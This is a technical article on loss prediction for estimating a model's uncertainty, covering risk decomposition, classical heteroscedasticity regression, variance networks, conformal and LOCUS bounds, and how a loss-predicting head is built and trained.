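# Predicting a model's own loss as a measure of its uncertainty

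## What it means to predict a model's own loss

Loss prediction is a method for estimating how much to trust a machine-learning model's outputs. Engineers train a much smaller component alongside the main model to predict how large the main model's error will be on each input. When the predicted error is high, the output deserves little trust. A hospital could then have a radiologist read the scan, or a company could send the question to a larger model.

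The simplest setting is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as photographs into classes. Most classifiers output a probability for every class, say 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". To train one, engineers give it examples with known labels and score each output with a loss, a number that is larger the worse the output fits the label. Classifiers usually use the log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class. If the photograph shows a cat, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats. If it shows a dog, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.303 nats. Models that predict a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, more often use the squared loss, the square of the difference between prediction and outcome.

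A neural network computes its output in layers, and an input's embedding is the vector of features computed just before the final layer. Similar inputs tend to have embeddings that are close together. A head is a small network that turns the embedding into an output. An ordinary classifier has one head, which produces the class probabilities. Loss prediction adds a second, the loss-predicting head, which produces a single number u(x) for each input x, called the uncertainty score. The network whose loss it predicts is called the main model. Computing u(x) requires only the input, whereas computing the actual loss also requires the correct label, which is unavailable when the model is in use.

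### Uncertainty as expected loss

*URL* (Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of uncertainty estimates for image models, states the central claim: "Uncertainty quantification is loss prediction." The idea comes from *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021), which trained a second model to predict the errors of a first. Someone who acts on a prediction bears the consequences when it is wrong, and the loss function measures how bad each consequence is. On this view, a prediction's uncertainty is the loss to expect from relying on it.

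*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) traces the idea of measuring uncertainty by expected loss to work that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1962. A decision-maker with beliefs about an unknown quantity picks the action with the lowest expected loss under those beliefs, and uses that expected loss as the measure of uncertainty. Under squared loss, the best action is to predict the mean, and the expected loss that remains is the variance. Under log loss, the best action is to report one's actual probabilities, and the expected loss that remains is the Shannon entropy. Two people with different stakes in the same prediction can therefore reasonably use different measures of its uncertainty, and no single number describes that uncertainty for every purpose.

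An expected loss is an average, and it matters a great deal which probabilities go into the average. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, distinguish subjective risk, which averages over the model's own probabilities, from objective risk, which averages over the true ones. Variance and entropy in DeGroot's sense are subjective. They can be tiny for a model that is confidently wrong, which is why Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that uncertainty computed from a model alone is no reliable guide to whether to trust it. A loss-predicting head aims at the objective kind, because its training targets are losses on real labels. The quantity it tries to estimate is the pointwise risk:

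R(f, x) = E[ loss(Y, f(x)) | x ]

f is the main model, x is one input, and Y is the label. Y is random because two photographs can look the same and still have different labels. The average is over all the labels x could have, weighted by their true proportions. Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, call this average a natural measure of a model's expected error, but note that nobody can compute it because the true proportions are unknown. Every practical method therefore estimates it.

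### How single losses teach an average

Training data seem a poor basis for that estimate. The pointwise risk is an average over possible labels, and each training input usually comes with exactly one label and therefore one loss. Fitting the head by squared error gets around this. Write L for the observed loss at input x and u for the head's output there. Adding and subtracting R(f, x) inside the square gives

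E[ (u − L)² | x ] = (u − R(f, x))² + Var(L | x)

The cross term vanishes because L − R(f, x) averages to zero, by the definition of R. The variance term does not depend on u, so the head cannot change it. The first term reaches its minimum of zero when u equals R(f, x). A head that minimises squared error therefore outputs the mean loss at each input, even though no single training example shows that mean. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) sets up the same kind of regression and reaches the same optimum, the expected loss under the true label probabilities.

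The averaging happens across inputs. A head computes its output from the embedding, so photographs with nearly the same embedding get nearly the same score. Suppose the data contain ten blurry pictures that the network embeds almost identically, seven labeled "cat" and three labeled "dog". The head must give all ten about the same score, and the single score with the least squared error is the mean of their ten losses.

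The algebra depends on a few assumptions. The embedding has to keep whatever distinguishes easy inputs from hard ones, the head has to be flexible enough to express the pattern, and there must be enough data to estimate the averages accurately. The losses in the training set also have to resemble the losses on new inputs, and they often don't when the main model has already fitted the training examples. Finally, the head has to be trained with squared error. Absolute error would lead it to predict the median loss, which for a classifier that is usually right can be close to zero on an input where the mean is large.

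### Two sources of risk

A large pointwise risk can have two quite different causes, and under the common losses they simply add up.

For squared loss, let μ(x) be the true average outcome at x and σ²(x) the variance of outcomes around it. The same trick of adding and subtracting the mean gives

R(f, x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

or noise variance plus squared bias. If temperatures on days like tomorrow average 20 degrees with a variance of 4, a forecast of 21 has a risk of 4 + 1 = 5. A better forecaster can get rid of the 1. The 4 stays.

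For log loss, let p(y) be the true probability of label y at x, and q(y) the probability that the model assigns to it. The loss −ln q(y) equals −ln p(y) + ln(p(y)/q(y)). Averaging both sides over the true labels gives

R(f, x) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) is the entropy of the true label distribution and KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. The entropy term is the loss that a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the odds would still incur.

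These are two cases of a general rule. A loss is strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only when the forecast equals the true odds, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. Alamri and colleagues explain that, for every such loss on a full probability forecast, the pointwise risk splits into a generalised entropy, which depends only on the true odds, and a divergence between the true odds and the forecast.

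The two parts have names. The part that comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, σ²(x) or H(p), is the aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice. It is the risk that remains even for the best possible predictor. Whatever the main model loses beyond that is its excess risk:

excess risk = R(f, x) − aleatoric part

Excess risk measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and could be removed by more data or a better model. Lahlou and colleagues make a good case for defining it this way. A model can fall short because it saw too little data, but also because its architecture or training procedure cannot reach the right answer. A common alternative is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. If they all make the same systematic mistake, their disagreement is near zero even though the excess risk is large.

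Bickford Smith and colleagues would drop the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" because, they argue, researchers have used each word for several distinct quantities and then confused them. For example, researchers sometimes mistake a model's estimate of the noise in the data for the noise itself, though the estimate can be badly off when data are scarce. The risk decomposition avoids this mistake by defining both parts in terms of the true odds, but this makes both parts unobservable.

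Aleatoric risk is the part that no model could remove while the input stays fixed. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) give the example of the question "Who won the race?" Given only those words, even an ideal system has to spread its probability over many answers, and the resulting risk counts as aleatoric. Once the user says which race, much of that risk disappears, with no change to the model. They therefore split aleatoric risk into the amount a clarification is expected to remove and the amount that would remain. A blurry photograph is similar, because a sharper one might remove the uncertainty.

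### A worked example

Suppose that among photographs like x, 70% show a cat and 30% show a dog, and that the main model assigns 0.9 to cat and 0.1 to dog. The model picks the likelier class but is overconfident. The pointwise risk under log loss is

0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.765 nats

and this is what an ideal head would output. The entropy of the true 0.7/0.3 odds accounts for 0.611 of it, and the divergence between those odds and the model's probabilities for the other 0.154. Most of the expected loss here is ambiguity that no classifier could avoid.

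Without a loss-predicting head, one could instead use the entropy of the model's own 0.9/0.1 prediction. This self-entropy is the average loss the model would incur if its probabilities were true. Here it is 0.325 nats, less than half the actual average loss. Whether a head predicts the loss better than self-entropy in practice depends on how far the main model's probabilities are from the truth and whether the head has the information to detect the difference.

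The same photograph yields different numbers under other losses. The Brier score sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. The formulas of Kotelevskii and Panov give these values:

| Loss | Pointwise risk (ideal head) | Aleatoric part | Excess risk | Expected loss if the model's probabilities were true |
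|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (nats) | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 | 0.325 |
| Brier score | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Zero-one loss | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |

Under zero-one loss, the model has no excess risk, because it already chooses the better class and this loss does not penalize overconfidence. A statement about a model's epistemic uncertainty is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the loss.

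The example also shows how noisy the training signal is. Each individual loss at x is either 0.105 or 2.303, and the variance of these losses is about 1.01. Even a head that predicted the risk of 0.765 exactly would have a mean squared error of about 1.01 on inputs like this one, so a high training error does not by itself mean that the head has failed. Averaging the losses over 100 comparable photographs would estimate the risk with a standard error of about 0.10 nats. That is precise enough to show that the self-entropy of 0.325 is far too low, but it is imprecise relative to the model error of 0.154.

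The head's output also doesn't show how much of the risk is aleatoric and how much comes from model error. A score of 0.60 could come from a photograph with true odds of about 0.71 to 0.29 that the model predicts exactly, or from an unmistakable cat to which the model gave a cat probability of only 0.55. With two classes, ambiguity alone cannot contribute more than ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so an accurate score of 0.765 means there is some model error. Below that limit, separating the two parts requires an independent estimate of the aleatoric part, which is then subtracted from the score.

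### Ranking, abstaining and getting the size right

People use uncertainty scores for several jobs, and a score that does one of them well can fail at another.

The first is to rank wrong answers above right ones by uncertainty score. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Say a model gets two inputs wrong, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right, with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and a value of 0.5 means, as Kirchhof and colleagues note, that the score predicts no better than a random guess.

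Even an ideal head for log loss does not always rank inputs by how likely the model is to misclassify them. The cat photograph above has an expected log loss of 0.765 nats, and the model is wrong on it 30% of the time. A second photograph has true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the model outputs exactly those. Its expected log loss is lower, at 0.673 nats, but the model is wrong on it 40% of the time. The head correctly predicts a larger loss for the first photograph, but the second is the better place to start when looking for misclassified pictures. A head trained on zero-one loss would rank the second higher.

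Abstaining means refusing to answer when the score passes a threshold. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how well a classifier abstains by plotting accuracy on the answered inputs against coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and every wrong answer gets a higher score than every correct one, it can answer 80% of inputs without a mistake. At 90% coverage, the best possible accuracy is 0.8/0.9, or about 89%. Real systems fall below this best possible curve, partly because some labels are unpredictable and their scores rank inputs in the wrong order.

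Good ranking helps with abstention, but the result also depends on the main model's accuracy. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reports an example on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two evidential deep learning methods had clearly the best AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones, but they lost that lead on abstention because their classifiers were less accurate.

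The predictor must also match the actual size of the loss. If a clinic wants to refer a scan whenever the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of a radiologist's time, it needs to know that a score of 0.5 means an average loss of 0.5. A score with this property is calibrated. Good calibration and good ranking don't imply each other. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes the predicted losses wrong. A head that outputs the overall average loss for every input is calibrated but doesn't rank the inputs at all.

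Rabanser and Papernot prove that when a model can abstain, recalibration that preserves the order of its scores cannot improve accuracy at a given coverage, because the model still answers the same inputs. They also tested temperature scaling, a popular correction that divides a classifier's raw outputs by one constant before converting them to probabilities, and that can reorder inputs slightly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it consistently improved calibration but left the shortfall in abstention largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks, which changes the order, gave the largest improvement.

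A designer can therefore give up one property for another. Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024) did this in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, where they built heads for other people to reuse on new image collections. They replaced squared error with a ranking objective, which trains the head only to give the higher score to the input with the higher loss in each pair. They accepted that the scores are uncalibrated and argued that this matters little at that stage, since nobody can calibrate a score for a task that is not yet known. A user who needs actual loss sizes from such a head has to fit them afterwards on labelled examples from the new task.

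## The regression methods behind the idea

Statisticians were fitting models to prediction errors decades before anyone added a second output head to a neural network. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line through data, gives every point equal weight. That is the best choice only when the noise is equally large everywhere, and often it isn't. For example, spending varies more among rich households than among poor ones. Noise whose variance changes with the inputs is called heteroscedastic. Statisticians wanted to detect such noise because it makes the usual standard errors wrong, and to measure it so that they could give the noisy points less weight.

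### Regressing on residuals

A residual, e, is the difference between an observed outcome and the model's prediction for it. Nobody can observe the variance of the noise at a single input, but *The Generalized Regression Model and Heteroscedasticity*, a chapter of William Greene's econometrics textbook, gives a way to estimate it. In large samples, approximately,

e² = σ²(x) + v

where σ²(x) is the noise variance at input x and v averages to zero. Each squared residual is therefore a very noisy measurement of the variance, and a second regression, with e² as the outcome, averages the noise away. This is the earlier argument about the ten blurry photographs, with the squared residual as the loss.

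In 1969 Herbert Glejser proposed regressing the absolute residual, |e|, on a variable z that seemed to affect the size of the noise, and testing whether the slope differed from zero. In 1976 Andrew Harvey modeled the variance as exp(γ₁ + γ₂z), which can never be negative. γ₁ and γ₂ can be estimated by regressing log e² on z.

However, a regression on logarithms underestimates the variance, because it estimates the average logarithm, and exponentiating that gives less than the average of the original values. With normally distributed errors, the estimate of γ₁ is about 1.27 too low, so the implied variance is only about 28% of the true one. Greene's chapter points out that this does no harm if the variances serve only as relative weights, since a common factor cancels. It would matter to anyone who wanted the actual size of the error.

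Breusch and Pagan (1979), in *A Simple Test for Heteroscedasticity and Random Coefficient Variation*, built a test from squared residuals that econometricians still use. It takes four steps:

1. Fit the main regression by ordinary least squares.
2. Square the residuals and divide them by their average.
3. Regress the results on the variables that might drive the noise.
4. Take half of the variation that this second regression explains (its explained sum of squares).

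If the noise is constant, the test statistic follows a known distribution, so a large value is evidence that the noise varies. Greene's chapter applies the test to 72 observations of credit card spending, with income and squared income as the possible sources of the variation. The statistic is 41.9, well above the 5% significance threshold of 5.99. A later variant that does not assume normal errors gives only 6.19, so the evidence for varying noise is much weaker than it appears from the original test.

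The second regression can also miss a pattern because it fits the wrong shape. Zaman (1995), in *On the Inconsistency of the Breusch-Pagan Test*, proved that the test detects only variances that change linearly with the chosen variables. If the noise is large at both ends of a range and small in the middle, a straight line through the squared residuals can be flat, and more data will not help. A loss-predicting head that is too simple for its embedding would fail in the same way.

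### From tests to predicted error sizes

By the 1980s some statisticians considered the size of the errors worth knowing for its own sake. Davidian and Carroll (1986), in *Variance Function Estimation*, noted that engineers often need to "estimate the error made in predicting a new observation", which is nearly a definition of loss prediction. They showed that most existing methods fit the main model, transform its absolute residuals, and regress the result on the inputs. The methods differ mainly in the transformation.

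| Outcome in the second regression | What the fitted value estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Squared residual | Mean squared error | A few very large residuals can dominate the fit |
| Absolute residual | Mean absolute error | Turning it into a variance requires knowing the shape of the noise |
| Logarithm of the absolute residual | Mean log error | Residuals near zero turn into extreme outliers |

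Davidian and Carroll found that, with normal errors, a weighted regression on absolute residuals is 12% less efficient than the standard method, which uses squared residuals, so it needs about 14% more data for the same precision. When a small share of the errors comes from a much wider distribution, the absolute version is twice as efficient as the squared one. For the logarithmic version, they recommended discarding the few smallest residuals first.

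Statisticians also dealt with an early form of overfitting. Fitting a regression pulls it toward the data points used, so its residuals are smaller than its errors on new data. In a linear model with constant noise, p coefficients and N data points, the average squared residual is about (1 − p/N) times the true noise variance, or 80% of it with 20 coefficients and 100 points. Statisticians can correct for this because they can use linear algebra to calculate the exact shrinkage at each point. No such formula exists for a deep network with more weights than training examples.

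All of these methods require the analyst to guess the form of the variance function. Fan and Yao (1998), in *Efficient Estimation of Conditional Variance Functions in Stochastic Regression*, removed the guess. Chen, Cheng and Peng, in *Conditional Variance Estimation in Heteroscedastic Regression Models*, write the procedure out. To estimate the variance at a point x:

1. Fit a straight line to the data near x by choosing a and b to minimise Σ (Yᵢ − a − b(Xᵢ − x))² K((Xᵢ − x)/h₂). The function K gives nearby points more weight, and the bandwidth h₂ sets how far "nearby" extends. The intercept a is the estimated mean at x.
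2. Do this at every data point and compute the squared residuals r̂ᵢ = (Yᵢ − estimated mean at Xᵢ)².
3. Fit a second local line near x, with r̂ᵢ in place of Yᵢ and a separate bandwidth h₁. Its intercept is the estimated variance at x.

Fan and Yao showed that with enough data, this works as well as if the true mean were known, because a small error in the estimated mean adds only its square to the expected squared residual. If the estimated mean is off by 0.1, the expected squared residual rises by just 0.01.

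The estimate can be negative because a local line can fall below zero. Chen and colleagues therefore fit the line to the logarithm of the squared residuals and exponentiate the result. They then multiply these predictions by the average ratio of the actual squared residuals to the exponentiated predictions, which corrects the downward bias in Harvey's method. When the errors have heavy tails (a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom), their estimate has about 27% of the variance of Fan and Yao's, but this advantage disappears by nine degrees of freedom. Someone training a head on losses that vary over several orders of magnitude could use the same correction.

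Fan and Yao's result also depends on the mean being easy to estimate. Levine and co-authors found that when the true mean function is rough, the most accurate estimate of the mean is a poor basis for estimating the variance. That estimate has less noise but some bias, which ends up in the squared residuals. They recommend a mean estimate with as little bias as possible, even if it is noisier.

### What a squared residual contains

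Loss prediction differs from variance estimation in how it treats the main model's bias. The bias distorts an estimate of the noise variance, but it belongs in a prediction of the loss because it contributes to the model's error.

Suppose inputs like x lead to outcomes of 10 and 16 equally often, and the model predicts 12. The squared residuals are 4 and 16, with a mean of 10. The true average outcome is 13, so the noise variance is 9 (each outcome lies 3 away from 13) and the squared bias is (12 − 13)² = 1. A loss-predicting head should output their sum, 10. If retraining changes the main model's prediction to 13, the head should output 9, although the data have not changed. A variance estimator should output 9 in both cases.

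Laboratories can estimate the 9 directly, without a model, by measuring the outcome several times at the same input and computing the spread of the results. This is less precise than using residuals. Davidian and Carroll calculate that for normal data with m measurements per input, its relative efficiency is (m − 1)/m, which is only half for duplicates. But it isolates the aleatoric part, and subtracting that from the predicted loss leaves the excess risk, here 1.

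### Networks with a mean and a variance output

Nix and Weigend applied these methods to neural networks in 1994. In *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, they added a second output to a network that predicted a quantity. The first output, f(x), was the usual prediction. The second, v(x), estimated the variance around it, and an exponential function kept it positive. The variance output had its own hidden layer, which received both the raw input and the features the network had learned for predicting f(x). In their experience, results were worse when this layer received only those features.

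No data set comes with a correct variance for each input. They solved this with likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the data it has seen. Assume that outcomes follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean f and variance v. Up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of one outcome y is

½ ln v + (y − f)² / (2v)

The second term penalises a variance that is too small for the error that occurred, and the first penalises one that is needlessly large.

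With the mean held fixed, this is loss prediction. Write r² for the squared residual and m for its average at x. The expected negative log-likelihood is ½ ln v + m/(2v), and its derivative with respect to v is

(v − m) / (2v²)

The derivative is negative when v is below m and positive when v is above it, so the minimum is at v = m. Fitting v to the squared residuals with a squared-error loss gives the same value, because the mean minimises squared error. In the example, both methods give 10, not 9. The derivation uses only the average of r², so it holds even when the errors are not Gaussian.

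The two objectives do differ when the output cannot match m everywhere. Squared error gives the same penalty for predicting 2 where the truth is 1 as for predicting 101 where the truth is 100. Under the likelihood, the first penalty is 0.097 and the second is about 0.00002, because the penalty depends on the ratio of v to m. Training with squared error will therefore lead a network with limited capacity to focus on fitting large losses, while training with the likelihood will lead it to reduce the proportional error on every loss.

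Nix and Weigend trained their network in three phases:

1. Split the data in half, and train the mean on one half with ordinary squared error.
2. Freeze the mean, and train the variance output to predict the squared errors on the other half.
3. Split the data again, unfreeze everything, and train both outputs together by likelihood.

The second phase effectively trains a loss-predicting head, using a frozen main model and its errors on data it had not trained on. The paper also explains that v(x) is the sum of the noise and the model's own misfit.

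They first tested the method on artificial data with known noise. On new data, the predicted error size had a correlation of 0.548 with the actual absolute error. Single errors are so noisy that even the true noise level had a correlation of only 0.584. The second test used measurements of a laser's intensity, where the noise was small and roughly uniform, so differences in predicted error mostly reflected the model's misfit. The correlation on new data fell to 0.366. On the training data, 69% of the errors were smaller than the predicted standard deviation, close to the 68% expected for a Gaussian. On new data only 63% were, so the network somewhat underestimated its errors there.

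### Why joint training can neglect hard inputs

The third phase needs care, because the variance output now affects how the mean learns. Differentiating the negative log-likelihood with respect to the prediction f gives

(f − y) / v

Under the likelihood, each example's gradient on the predicted mean is proportional to its error divided by its predicted variance, v. Suppose an easy input has an error of 0.1, a hard one has an error of 1, and v matches their squared errors, 0.01 and 1. Under squared error, the gradients are proportional to 0.1 and 1, so the hard input has ten times as much influence on the mean as the easy one. Under the likelihood, they are proportional to 10 and 1, so it has a tenth as much.

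This can reinforce itself. Inputs that the network fits early get a low predicted variance and more weight, which improves their fit further. Inputs that it has not fitted yet look noisy and lose weight, so the network stops learning them. Nix and Weigend warned of this and trained the mean first to avoid it. Later researchers commonly trained both outputs together from the start.

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) give a severe example of this problem in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. They trained a network to fit a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.4 and almost no noise (a standard deviation of 0.01). The network found the best fit within 100,000 updates when trained by squared error, but when trained by likelihood it had still not fitted part of the curve after ten million, and predicted high variance there instead.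 They calculated that the effect was like sampling the training examples unevenly, with the chance of drawing a given point from the poorly fitted region falling from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

Ignoring hard inputs is sometimes the right thing to do, because a network wastes capacity by fitting outcomes that are mostly noise. But noise and patterns that the network has yet to learn both produce large squared residuals, so the variance output cannot distinguish them. In a data set about predicting the motion of objects, Seitzer and colleagues found that the examples the network ignored were the most important ones, because they contained the physical interactions.

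To remedy this, they multiply each example's loss by v^β. A stop-gradient holds this factor constant during differentiation, so the network cannot lower the loss by shrinking it. The gradient with respect to the mean becomes (f − y)/v^(1−β). Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary likelihood, and setting it to 1 trains the mean exactly as squared error would. They generally got the best compromise at β = 0.5.

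A separate loss-predicting head avoids this problem because the main model keeps its own loss and the predicted error never reweights its training examples. Kirchhof and colleagues say this separation set loss prediction apart from the other methods in their benchmark, and suggest that those methods might copy it.

### From a predicted error size to a guarantee

A predicted error size can be wrong, and nothing so far limits how wrong. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee by checking predictions against labelled data that the models have not seen. In its simplest form it gives every prediction an interval of the same width. The normalised version uses a predicted error size, s(x), to make the interval wider where the model does worse:

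1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training f or s.
2. For each, divide the absolute residual by s(x).
3. Sort these ratios and take the k-th smallest, q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the tolerated failure rate.
4. For a new input, report the interval from f(x) − q·s(x) to f(x) + q·s(x).

With 19 examples and α = 0.1, k is 18. If the 18th smallest ratio is 1.8, a house with a predicted error of $20,000 gets an interval of plus or minus $36,000, and one with a predicted error of $100,000 gets plus or minus $180,000.

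The guarantee comes from counting. If the new example comes from the same source as the other 19, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The interval contains the true value when that ratio is among the lowest 18, which happens with probability 18/20, or 90%. Calibration guarantees this average coverage however poorly s(x) predicts the error, but how coverage varies between inputs depends on s(x). If s(x) is useless, the intervals will contain the true value too often on easy inputs and too rarely on hard ones.

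Barreto, de Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, bound the loss instead of the outcome. Their method, LOCUS, takes a trained main model and any loss function, and estimates the whole distribution of the loss at each input. They split the labelled data not used in training into two parts. They use the first part to fit a model F(z | x) of the probability that the loss at x is at most z. They use the second to check that model by computing W = F(Z | x), which is where each actual loss Z falls in its predicted distribution.

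If F is correct, 90% of the W values lie below 0.9. If F is too optimistic, losses are higher than it predicts, and the 90th percentile of the W values might be 0.96. LOCUS then uses the 96th percentile of the predicted distribution instead of the 90th. The loss on a new input stays below the resulting bound, U(x), with a probability of at least 90%, however bad F is. As with conformal intervals, this guarantee holds on average over inputs. It holds at each input separately only if F becomes accurate as data accumulate.

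A user who cannot tolerate a loss above τ accepts a prediction when U(x) ≤ τ and sends the rest for review. An accepted prediction with a loss above τ must have a loss above U(x), which happens for at most 10% of all predictions, accepted or not. If the user accepts only half of them, the guarantee alone allows up to 20% of the accepted ones to have a loss above τ. Barreto and colleagues expect the rate among accepted predictions to be close to 10% in practice, and it was on nearly all data sets in their experiments.

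Two house-price predictions show why it helps to model the loss separately. In the first, the main model valued a house at $337,830, but it sold for $150,000. A separate estimate of how much prices vary among such houses gave a standard deviation of $17,150, which suggests a safe prediction. The LOCUS bound on the error was $188,920, slightly above the actual error of $187,830. For the second house, the estimated standard deviation was higher, at $76,950, but the bound was lower, at $67,930, and the model was off by only $2,850. These cases are hand-picked, and the close match between bound and error in the first is not typical, because errors should usually fall well below a 90% bound.

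The systematic comparison covered 13 regression data sets. Barreto and colleagues set τ so that about 30% of predictions counted as bad, then accepted the 70% that each method ranked safest. Random selection would leave about 30% bad predictions among those accepted, and a perfect ranking would leave almost none. On house prices, about 19% of the predictions accepted using LOCUS were bad, compared with 27% for estimated label variance and 35% for a detector of unusual inputs. On the data set where LOCUS did best, 9% were bad, compared with 23% for label variance. On the star data set, all the methods stayed near 29%, barely better than chance, although Barreto and colleagues describe the improvement as substantial on every data set.

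LOCUS takes more work than an ordinary loss-predicting head because it has to learn a distribution rather than an average, but that distribution shows how large the error could be. For the overvalued house, the estimated median error was $38,640, about a fifth of the bound.

### How much loss prediction borrowed

Kirchhof and colleagues write that earlier methods treated uncertainty in regression as a secondary regression task, and that their classification head applies the same principle to a classifier's loss. For the earlier methods, they cite Laves et al. (2020), Levi et al. (2022), Upadhyay et al. (2023), Lahlou et al. (2023) and Yoo and Kweon (2019). The mathematics supports the comparison, but the five works do not form a single line of research.

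Three of them follow the approach of Nix and Weigend. Laves and colleagues trained networks on medical images to output a mean and a variance, using a Gaussian likelihood, and then rescaled the variances on held-out data. Levi and colleagues also rescaled predicted variances, and called a network calibrated if the mean squared error among inputs with a predicted variance of v is v. Upadhyay and colleagues also fit the spread of the errors by likelihood. None of the three trains an output by regression on the observed loss, but their variance outputs still estimate the expected squared loss, for the reason derived above.

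The other two, DEUP by Lahlou and colleagues and the method of Yoo and Kweon, learn from losses directly. Yoo and Kweon designed their method for active learning, the problem of choosing which unlabelled examples to label. Their head learns which of two inputs has the higher loss, so it does not estimate an average loss. They also tested it on image classification, so loss prediction had been applied to classifiers four years before the 2023 benchmark.

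The closest predecessors of a head trained by squared error, Fan and Yao's second regression and Nix and Weigend's second phase, are therefore older than anything on that list. Both fit the main model first, compute its squared errors, and regress those errors on the inputs. If the target is the main model's log loss instead of its squared error, the result is essentially the classification head.

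In Gaussian regression under squared loss, the expected loss equals the variance of the target only when the prediction equals the true mean. Kirchhof and colleagues state the equality without this condition. In the example above, the variance is 9 and the expected loss is 10.

A regression model that outputs only a number gives no indication of its own error, so any reasonable second regression of that error adds information. A classifier already provides its self-entropy, so a head is worth training only if it predicts the loss better than self-entropy does.

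## How the head is built and trained

Training the main model already requires computing its loss on every example, so the targets for a loss-predicting head take no extra computation. Most of the design work goes into choosing a sensible way to score the head's predictions and keeping the head from interfering with the main model.

### One training step

Take the photograph from the first section, which the classifier scores at 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and suppose that its label is "dog". A training step then runs as follows:

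1. The main model turns the photograph x into its embedding, e(x).
2. The classifier's final layer turns the embedding into the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.
3. The training code computes the cross-entropy, which is the usual name for the log loss when training classifiers. Here it is −ln 0.1, or 2.303.
4. The code makes a detached copy of that number. The copy has the same value, but it counts as a constant when the code works out the gradients, which tell it how to adjust each weight.
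5. The head takes e(x) and outputs a predicted loss, say u = 0.6.
6. The code computes the head's own loss, (0.6 − 2.303)² = 2.90.
7. It adds the two losses and updates the weights to lower the total.

In their 2023 benchmark, Kirchhof and colleagues minimised this joint objective:

total loss = CE(y, f(x)) + λ · ( u(e(x)) − CE_detached(y, f(x)) )²

CE is the cross-entropy, y is the label, and λ sets how much the head's loss counts. The search for the best λ covered values between 0.01 and 0.99. With λ = 0.1, the total in the example is 2.303 + 0.290 = 2.593.

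The gradient with respect to the head's output u is 2λ(u − CE), which is negative here, so the update raises u. A similar photograph labelled "cat" lowers u, and over many such photographs the increases and decreases balance when u equals the pointwise risk of 0.765.

### What detaching the loss prevents

Training can make the head's prediction match the loss by changing either the prediction or the loss. Kirchhof and colleagues detach the loss to rule out the second option.

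Without the detachment, the head's term would also produce a gradient for the classifier. The derivative of the total with respect to the cross-entropy would be

1 + 2λ(CE − u)

instead of 1. Suppose λ = 0.5 and the head predicts a loss of 1.5 on a photograph where the actual loss is 0.105. The derivative is then 1 − 1.395 = −0.395. Its sign has flipped, so the update would make the classifier worse on a photograph that it gets right, just to bring its loss closer to the prediction.

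Without detachment, training would distort the classifier's probabilities even if the head were perfect. When u equals the mean loss at each input, the expected total is the mean loss plus λ times the variance of the loss. A two-class classifier can lower that variance by moving its probabilities toward 0.5, where the loss is the same for either label. For photographs that show a cat 70% of the time, cross-entropy alone is lowest when the classifier reports 0.70, but with λ = 0.5 the total is lowest when it reports about 0.61.

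### Where to attach the head

Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, connected their head to several depths of the main model, so that it could use whichever layers carried useful information. One of their main models was ResNet-18, an image network with four main blocks of layers. The head works like this:

1. Each block outputs a set of feature maps, which are grids showing how strongly a feature appears at each place in the image. The head averages each map into a single number, a step called global average pooling.
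2. For each block, a fully connected layer converts these averages into 128 numbers.
3. The head joins the four sets into a vector of 512 numbers, and a last layer turns that vector into one predicted loss.

For an object detector they connected the head to six layers, and for a network that locates body joints to two.

*Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* uses only the final embedding as input to the head. The head is a multilayer perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers, with two hidden layers of 512 units and a last layer that outputs one number. A softplus function, ln(1 + eᶻ), keeps that number positive. On ViT-Base, a mid-sized vision transformer whose embedding has 768 numbers, the head has about 0.66 million weights, compared with 17 million in the classifier's final layer, which covers some 21,000 classes.

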